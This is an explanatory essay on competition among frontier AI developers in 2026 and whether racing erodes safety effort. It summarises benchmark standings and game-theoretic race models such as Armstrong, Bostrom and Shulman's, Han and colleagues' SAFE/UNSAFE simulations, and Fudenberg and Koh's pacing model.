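# Competition among AI developers and its effect on safety effort

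## The race and the argument that it crowds out safety

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. At the end of 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are not far behind. They all compete for customers, researchers, computing hardware, investors' money and the prestige of having the best model. This competition is a race to the extent that arriving first, or staying ahead, brings a reward that companies that are behind do not get.

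People have long argued that the race among AI developers erodes safety effort, meaning what a developer uses or gives up to make its models less dangerous. This includes money, staff, computing power, testing time and safeguards, as well as any releases or training runs the developer holds back. A developer can make a great effort and still build something dangerous, or make little effort and avoid accidents by luck, so accident records are only indirect evidence of effort.

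### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace three points are worth about ten weeks. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by an average of 8 points and four months, which would make three points worth about six weeks. Both conversions are rough, but they put Google around two months behind.

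A rival watching only public releases would also have seen Google's gap shrink from twelve points to three in about six weeks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157. That score probably understates what Google could have built at the time, because Flash models are its smaller and cheaper line.

The lead changes often. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures track models, so they may count a company overtaking its own model as a change and understate how long companies hold the lead.

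The gap between developers varies with the measure used. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, with 58 points, while GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Yet five companies, including Moonshot and Meta, had the best score on at least one of the nine tests behind that index. Within about three weeks, Google had taken the lead on the index with Gemini 4 Carbon and then lost it to Claude Fable 5.2, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

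By the end of November it was hard to say which developer was ahead. Anthropic led on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new test of professional work, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ran for the research firm SemiAnalysis (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Google came first on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, in the weekly table that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced. Fable 5.2 was eighth in that table but first for front-end coding. These tests measure different things, and an overall lead of a few points can hide a larger lead in one field.

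Competition for customers shows most plainly in prices. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at 20% below its predecessor's standard rates, and claimed a better score than Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic had just lowered the price of its own top model, shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Investors pull in the same direction. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the companies' heads called for slower development. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety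 concerns would delay his company's listing.)

### The argument in five premises

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that a race for the lead in AI could push competitors to cut corners on safety, and that talk of a race could help start one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave a fuller version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), where they asked how competition affects a company's reasons for taking care. The argument has since become standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists race dynamics among the things that make every other AI risk worse, because they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing.

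The argument assumes that several companies are building a similar system and that each values first place above second and second above third. If one company moves people and money from safety testing to development, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once they have all done it, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are more dangerous. This race to the bottom ends in an equilibrium where no company gains by restoring its own safety effort alone. Askell and colleagues note that, at the extreme, the companies could cut safety effort so much that winning would barely be worthwhile.

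The argument has five premises:

1. Arriving first pays.
2. Safety effort costs speed.
3. Rivals can catch up.
4. The harm from an unsafe model falls partly on others.
5. No developer can bind the rest.

The conclusion is that each developer puts less into safety than it would with less rivalry, and that all of them end up with less safety than each would prefer. If any of the five premises is false, the conclusion does not follow, although a developer may still neglect safety for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

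Arriving first pays only if there is a first-mover advantage, an extra reward that later arrivals miss. Askell and colleagues list the usual sources as patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also acknowledge that the advantage may not exist. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Their analysis therefore covers only cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage.

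The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, takes the top model's shrinking lead as a sign that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. That is a fair reading of the index, but it does not refute the premise. A company may gain little from a few weeks in first place yet lose a great deal by dropping out of the leading group. The argument also doesn't need a finish line, since companies hurry in a perpetual race to stay ahead too. And the reward would be far larger if one company's models sped up its own research so much that no other company could keep up. In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the case for a race with a definite end speculative. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were citing self-improving AI as their reason for wanting to slow down.

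**Safety effort slows a developer down.** Careful development takes testing, data work and research, and sometimes means delaying a product or never selling it. For the premise to hold, the last dollar or hour that a developer puts into safety must add less to its speed than it would elsewhere, and the developer must be able to move it. Safety work can meet this condition and still help progress somewhat. The premise fails for safety work that pays for itself, such as research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably and so makes it easier to sell. It holds most clearly for work that only delays a release, such as another month of testing on a finished model. One would therefore expect a race to reduce some kinds of safety effort and leave others unchanged, or even increase them.

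**Rivals can catch up.** A developer with a long lead can stop to be careful and still arrive first. For the premise to hold, the gap has to be shorter than the delay that safety would require. Of the five premises this one has the most direct support at the end of 2026: a company that held back a finished model for three months of extra tests would have had good reason to expect a rival to pass it. Askell and colleagues cite work on perpetual research races which suggests that they tend to collapse into a monopoly, with a leader so far ahead that it has less reason to trade safety for speed. The record since 2024 has gone the other way. (Chinese developers are further back, by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI.)

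The argument that competition crowds out safety depends on the race being both close and worth winning. But if rivals catch up within weeks, being first is worth less, so evidence that the race is close can weaken the case that it is worth winning.

**Harm falls partly on others.** Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, cutting corners becomes expensive. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The premise therefore requires a gap in these protections, so that some of the harm falls on people who cannot make the developer pay. Their example of harm to others is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens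 with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers.

They expect the gap to be wider for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developers themselves can barely measure it. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company or its insurer could pay. However, developers have some reason to be careful if a catastrophe would ruin them along with everyone else, though that reason may be too weak. The premise also explains why competition is usually welcome. A price war hurts every seller but helps buyers, so nobody outside the industry wants the sellers to end it. A race to the bottom on safety also hurts all the competitors, but it hurts the public too.

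**No developer can bind the rest.** If developers could sign a court-enforceable agreement, or if a government imposed a common rule on all of them, each could keep up its safety effort without fear of losing its place. The premise therefore requires that any such agreement or rule be absent or too weak to trust. Martin describes the situation in September 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma in which the companies' heads had called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up, but none wanted to slow down alone without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

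Developers can cooperate even without a binding rule. According to Askell and colleagues, cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, when they all gain a lot if everyone takes care, and when they all lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a developer loses little by being the only one to show restraint, and gains little by abandoning restraint while others keep to it. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything except the level of care.

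Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies want only profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case because wanting to avoid harm would nearly always make companies more careful. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so. The opposing claim, known as the race to the top, is that developers also compete on safety, so one developer's good practices spread to the others.

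### Three meanings of "erode"

The claim that competition erodes safety effort can mean that developers do less safety work, that they spend a smaller share of their budgets on it, or that they do too little for how capable their models have become. People on opposite sides of the dispute often have different meanings in mind.

A developer's safety spending can rise even as its share of total spending falls. For example, a hypothetical developer might spend 100 units in total one year, including 5 on safety, and 400 some years later, including 10 on safety. A company spokesman could correctly say that safety spending had doubled, while a critic could correctly say that its share had halved, from 5% to 2.5%.

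Whether 10 is enough depends on how much the later model needs, which neither number measures. Suppose the early model needed 4 to test and protect properly, and the later one needs 20 because it can do far more damage. Then the developer has gone from slightly more than enough to half of what it needs, even though it doubled its safety budget. If better tools had brought the later need down to 8, the same 10 would be ample, and the fall in share would be harmless. Adequacy matters most to everyone outside the company, but it is by far the hardest to measure, because there is no agreed figure for what a given capability requires. Amounts and shares are easier to find, so most of the available evidence concerns them.

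### The comparison the argument needs

All three meanings so far compare a developer with its own past. The crowding-out argument instead compares what a developer does under rivalry with what it would have done at the same time with less rivalry. Safety effort can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been in a less competitive market. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a new chief executive or a cheaper way of testing.

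In the invented example, suppose that with less rivalry the developer would have raised less money and moved more slowly, spending 200 in total and 8 on safety. Rivalry then increased safety spending from 8 to 10 but reduced its share of total spending from 4% to 2.5%. If the slower developer's weaker model needed only 10 in safety spending, the developer would have covered 80% of the need, compared with 50% when racing. So even when we compare the developer with what it would have done under less rivalry, whether rivalry eroded safety effort depends on what "erode" means.

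Competitive pressure can fall because there are fewer rivals, because one company has a longer lead, or because developers follow a common rule, and these changes may affect safety effort differently. Askell and colleagues begin with a company that is certain to be first, which has time to take care and still has to please customers. They expect a company that could shut out all later competitors to have weaker market reasons for care.

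Researchers can calculate safety effort under both stronger and weaker competition in a mathematical model, or assign people to either condition in an experiment. A real developer experiences only one of these conditions at a time. Evidence about the other has to come from the same company before a rival appeared, from industries in which the number of firms changed, or from documents in which a company states what it would do if its rivals were further behind.

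## The first mathematical models of the race

Several mathematical models of the AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the paper's model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each team decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

### Capability minus safety

Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. It picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety level. Only the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

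A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that e = 0.4 means a rival's win is 40% as bad as disaster. Enmity can be high even without hatred, as when the winner takes nearly all the profit.

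Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. Complete safety costs one point of score, so D = 0.2 means that the lead would pay for a fifth of complete safety. (Nobody can convert a three-point lead on Epoch AI's index into D, because nobody knows how many points complete safety would cost.)

If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

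s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the race's equilibrium.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.3, which would give it a higher expected payoff than the 0.25 from staying behind. With e = 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, equal to its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At lower enmity, the leader's safety level can exceed its lead because the runner-up also has something to lose if the winner is careless.

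Both teams would do better if they could bind themselves to complete safety. When e = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. With complete safety, the leader would still win, and the expected payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. The teams cut safety even though a disaster in this model ruins the team that causes it. Making a developer suffer from its own accidents is therefore not enough to stop the race to the bottom, at least when the prize is this large and nobody can make a binding promise.

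Shrinking the difference between winning and losing would also help. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, in which every developer promises to donate part of any extremely large profit from AI. If the two teams in the example with e = 0.5 promise to donate half the prize and value each donated dollar at 60 cents, the effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The teams have to trust the winner to pay, though, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

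### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, so the risk is lower. Lower enmity also reduces the risk or leaves it at zero.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because they shrink the gap between first and second place. With µ = 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If enmity is also 1 and all the teams know each other's capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

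What the teams know also matters. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
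| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to a state where teams didn't know even their own capability, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. As a result, adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With the same e and µ = 5, it lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. If every team knows all the capabilities, even a strong leader neglects safety when the runner-up is close in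 capability.

Armstrong's race has no luck in it, so the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states. It adds a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race, which sets how much a lead in score improves the chance of winning. In its formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach Armstrong's.

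A race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that small leads settle the outcome, because a state that cuts corners can be surer of benefiting. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only when the race is very decisive. In their example with high enmity (0.9), open information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. The warning that information is dangerous therefore applies to very decisive races and may be wrong for less decisive ones. Frontier developers are somewhere between the open and private cases, because they can test one another's released models but not the ones still in the lab.

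Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the theory, but they mostly show how fast states built weapons. A record of how careful those states were would be stronger evidence.

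The atomic bomb is a closer historical parallel. American, German and Soviet scientists published their results on nuclear fission while it was unclear whether a bomb would work. Once success looked likely, the Americans began working faster and in secret, and they went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so it is unclear from this case how much each contributed.

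### A race in many rounds

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, and in each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A developer that plays SAFE spends money on safety and moves at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE avoids that cost and moves faster, for example at speed 1.5. Developers share a small income in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. If others find out that a developer played UNSAFE, it earns nothing for that round. An UNSAFE developer may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

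The 100 players race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out an equilibrium. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move.

When the race is short and the prize is huge, the income from each round hardly matters. Two developers of the same type split the prize whether they are SAFE or UNSAFE, but UNSAFE developers finish s times as fast and, if they are UNSAFE throughout, lose their winnings to a disaster with probability p. Developers as a group therefore do better with SAFE play if s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, the threshold is a 33% chance of disaster.

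SAFE play spreads only when the risk of disaster is much higher. An UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half of it against an UNSAFE one. A SAFE developer gets half against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, UNSAFE play wins three times as much of the prize on average as SAFE play, before counting its speed (s) and the risk of disaster (p). SAFE play has the advantage only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78% for s = 1.5.

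When the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, UNSAFE play spreads even though it leaves developers worse off as a group. At 60%, for example, a population of UNSAFE developers earns 40% less than a population of SAFE developers. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is needed there. Above 78%, developers learn to play SAFE without regulation. With five developers in each race, that threshold rises to 94%, because a single UNSAFE developer can beat all the SAFE ones.

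In this model, speed is worth the risk when the chance of disaster is below 33%. At a 20% chance, UNSAFE developers earn 20% more than SAFE ones would, so a rule that forced everyone to play SAFE would go too far. However, Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even when they let a disaster harm others besides the developer that caused it, those others are only its competitors in the race. The public, who have no payoff in the model, could see a technology with a one-in-five chance of disaster very differently, and including their payoff would shrink the low-risk zone.

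Monitoring has little effect in the short race, because a developer caught playing UNSAFE loses only one round's income and can still win the prize. It matters more in a long race, where the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about their income each round. SAFE play does much better there, and Han and colleagues find that developers can even be too careful. With their main settings and no monitoring, developers that copy their rival's last move have an advantage over UNSAFE developers once the chance of disaster passes 25%, yet a population of UNSAFE developers would earn more than a SAFE one until the chance reaches 50%. This result depends on the assumption that the copying developers bear no risk of disaster, even though they switch to UNSAFE play after one round against an UNSAFE rival. When Han and colleagues make the harm fully shared, the gap between 25% and 50% closes.

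A regulator would need to know the risk and the gain in speed to tell which zone a race is in, and it probably won't know them early in a technology's life. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safety and punishing only those who break their commitment. In their simulations of the short race, this makes developers safer in the dilemma zone without suppressing fast development where the risk is low. It works partly because developers that are willing to commit play SAFE only if their rival commits too.

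Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), UNSAFE play becomes much less common when some developers compete with many rivals and most with only a few. But those simulations have at least 100 developers learning from one another, and the frontier has only a handful, so it's unclear how much of the result would hold there.

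### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

In Armstrong's model, it always helps if safety precautions slow teams down less. If complete safety slowed a team half as much, the same lead would allow twice as much safety. The leader in the first example could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe built a model in which a safety breakthrough doesn't always make AI development safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. Developers choose among versions of an AI system, and the more powerful versions are riskier. A safety breakthrough makes each version safer, but it also makes the riskier versions more attractive. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who go faster because they wear seatbelts lose some of the belts' benefit, but AI developers may lose all of the breakthrough's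 benefit because they also have rivals to beat.

A hypothetical developer gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and nothing otherwise. A cautious version of its system has a 40% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster if it wins. A powerful version has a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. The expected payoff is 0.38 for the cautious version (0.4 × 0.95) and 0.30 for the powerful one (0.6 × 0.5), so the developer chooses caution. If a breakthrough then cuts the powerful version's chance of disaster to 30%, its expected payoff rises to 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7). The developer switches to it, and the chance that a win ends in disaster rises from 5% to 30%. Further research would have to bring that risk below 5% before the developer's system was safer than at the start.

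A developer already using the powerful version would have become safer straight away. This is why Modeling Cooperation suggests that safety research may help most when developers are already reckless and can't easily get more performance by taking more risk. If they are fairly careful, only a large improvement is sure to help.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar threshold in a race between two states. In each period, a state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands it better. Making the technology safer can increase the total risk at first, by tempting a state to deploy a more dangerous version, but past a certain point more safety always reduces the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals need less encouragement to use the dangerous version. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk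 highly unlikely in practice, because in the model it explains, the increase depends on restrictive assumptions about how safety improves and how the winner is determined. The more modest claim that competition offsets part of a safety gain requires much weaker assumptions.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong's result that a closer race is always more dangerous. In their model, a state that is far behind gives up, and states that are level can each hope to win without taking the worst risks. The most dangerous rival can be one that is a little behind, hates to lose and could win only by neglecting safety. If such a state catches up, the risk falls. When enmity is moderate or the rival is far behind, the risk rises as the rival catches up, as in Armstrong's model.

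### One winner, one prize and a cost for safety

In Armstrong's model, the losers build nothing, so only the winner can cause a disaster. But all the frontier developers release AI models, often within weeks of one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues test the assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, in part because each side's own caution contributes less to overall safety. Armstrong's simpler model is therefore probably too optimistic about this risk.

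Models that assume a single prize may be too pessimistic. That assumption fits a race that self-improving AI could decide permanently. If AI remains a business with monthly revenue and frequent changes of leader, the long race modeled by Han and colleagues fits better, and in that race developers have more reason to be careful. These models can't show which kind of race the companies are in.

The models also assume that safety work slows developers down, so they can't be evidence that it does. In Armstrong's model, any added safety lowers a team's score, which leaves out safety work whose benefits to development make up for the time it takes. For safeguards that do slow a developer down, the models show how a race could lead sensible teams to take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. But nobody has measured the enmity between real developers or the size of a lead in units of safety,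 so a figure such as the 60% chance of disaster is an illustration rather than a forecast.

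## Newer models: number of firms, shared hazard and restraint

A shared hazard is a risk of catastrophe that would harm every developer, no matter which one caused it. It gives each developer a selfish reason to slow down. In Armstrong's earlier model, teams cut safety despite such a hazard. Economists who returned to the problem in 2026 found that a shared hazard restrains companies in some cases but not in others. Much depends on how many companies there are, whether they can see and respond to one another's moves, and how much one company reduces the danger by slowing down while the rest carry on.

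### More firms, same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that the firm's AGI causes a catastrophe, but it also delays the AGI and so reduces the firm's chance of finishing first.

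If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Since the total is fixed, the extra danger comes entirely from this shift toward speed.

The model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race. For example, suppose that a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Winning is then worth −2 on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10), so a firm would rather that nobody built the system. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, which is worth −6, so a firm that expects somebody to win would rather win itself.

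Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Bueno de Mesquita added that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone frees them from the pressure to keep up. On this account, executives can warn about AI and ask for rules while spending billions to build it, without contradicting themselves.

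Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because, as Dziuda explained, the firms have room to pursue both safety and capability, but with many firms, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms and help in one with many. It's hard to say whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below the critical number, since that depends on how much they value winning and fear a catastrophe.

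These results depend on the assumption that safety and speed draw on the same resources. Like the earlier models, these models leave out safety work that helps a firm win.

### Releasing now or waiting for a test

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a different choice, whether to release a finished product now or test it for longer. Two firms make this choice over two periods. Releasing a product reveals for certain whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe product after one period of harm. A firm that waits can run a test, but the test may miss an unsafe product. If one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

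In the simplest case, the test never misses an unsafe product. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5 in damages. An early release then loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), and the firms learn nothing from it that they wouldn't have learned from the test, so two firms acting together would wait.

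Whether they wait when acting separately depends on the early firm's later market share. The table applies the formulas of Choi and colleagues to this example, with both periods counting equally and the two products' risks partly correlated (a correlation of 0.5). It gives one firm's expected profit:

| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits alone | Both release |
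|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

With a share of 70%, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both release and earn 0.39 instead of 0.44, which is a race to the bottom. With a share of 60%, a firm prefers to do what its rival does, so there is one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both release. Choi and colleagues describe the second, which is worse for the firms, as driven by fear of missing out. With a share of 55%, each firm waits whatever its rival does.

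A race is more likely when the safety of the rivals' products is more strongly correlated. Early release pays off later only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, because otherwise the rival has no customers to take. Strongly correlated products are more often safe together. Choi and colleagues think AI systems are becoming more alike because companies build them with the same methods.

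Correlation can also have the opposite effect. If the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching its rival's release. When tests are poor, this information is valuable, and the two firms might earn the most if both released early. But each would rather let the other take the risk, so only one releases early, or neither does.

In the general case, with imperfect tests and imperfect correlation, both problems appear. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from a race to the bottom to too little early release. At still higher risk, no firm releases early, and firms acting together wouldn't either. (When the risk is so low that an early release pays for itself in the first period, both firms release at once, and that is also best for them jointly.)

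"Too little" here means too little for the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, society is usually best off if neither firm releases early.

Liability doesn't remove the race. Choi and colleagues calculate the damages that would make a firm's choice match society's as the total harm divided by one plus the consumers' benefit, measured in units of profit. If an unsafe product causes harm of 18 and a safe one gives consumers a benefit of 3, the damages are 18/(1 + 3) = 4.5. Two firms acting together would then make the right choice for society, but two rivals with a 70% first-mover share would still release too early.

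The model suits a product that a firm can withdraw. It doesn't include a shared hazard, meaning a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A firm with a safe product benefits when a rival's is unsafe, because it then has the market to itself.

### Choosing speed under a shared hazard

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause (speed 0) to a full race (speed 1). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how well institutions are prepared, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

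A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at rate α − β if both race, and at the slower rate g(α − β) if both advance only as fast as safety progress.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at rate a and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − a). Joint pacing carries no risk, so it is worth

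1/(r − g(α − β)).

In a joint race, profits grow faster, but the hazard works like extra discounting, because any future profit may never arrive. Racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that each firm gives up when both slow down. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this equals 0.5. If r = 3 and the hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth about 0.34.

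This comparison shows what the firms would choose jointly, but when they choose separately, each firm's decision depends on how it expects the other to behave. Pacing can be an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level it can't last, because a firm that stops pacing is sure to get at least the value of racing, whatever its rival does.

Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard, (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because a firm that slows down loses some of its own growth either way, but suffers less from its rival's progress only if the rival slows down too.

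The example therefore has three ranges of hazard. Below 0.5, firms race, and they would also choose to race if they decided jointly. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace. Above 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, two firms can be stuck in a race that both dislike. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit. Racing immediately yields 0.3448, and this small difference is enough to keep the leader racing.

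Even in the high range, firms may not hold back. If they are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so they may keep racing instead, which is why pacing works best if it starts early.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. In the model, that progress comes from outside the firms at no cost to them, so the model can predict whether they hold back development, which is one form of safety effort, but not whether they spend enough on safety research. If they had to fund the research themselves, each might rely on the other to do it.

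Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Applying their formula to the example with a constant hazard gives a maximum delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before deployment.

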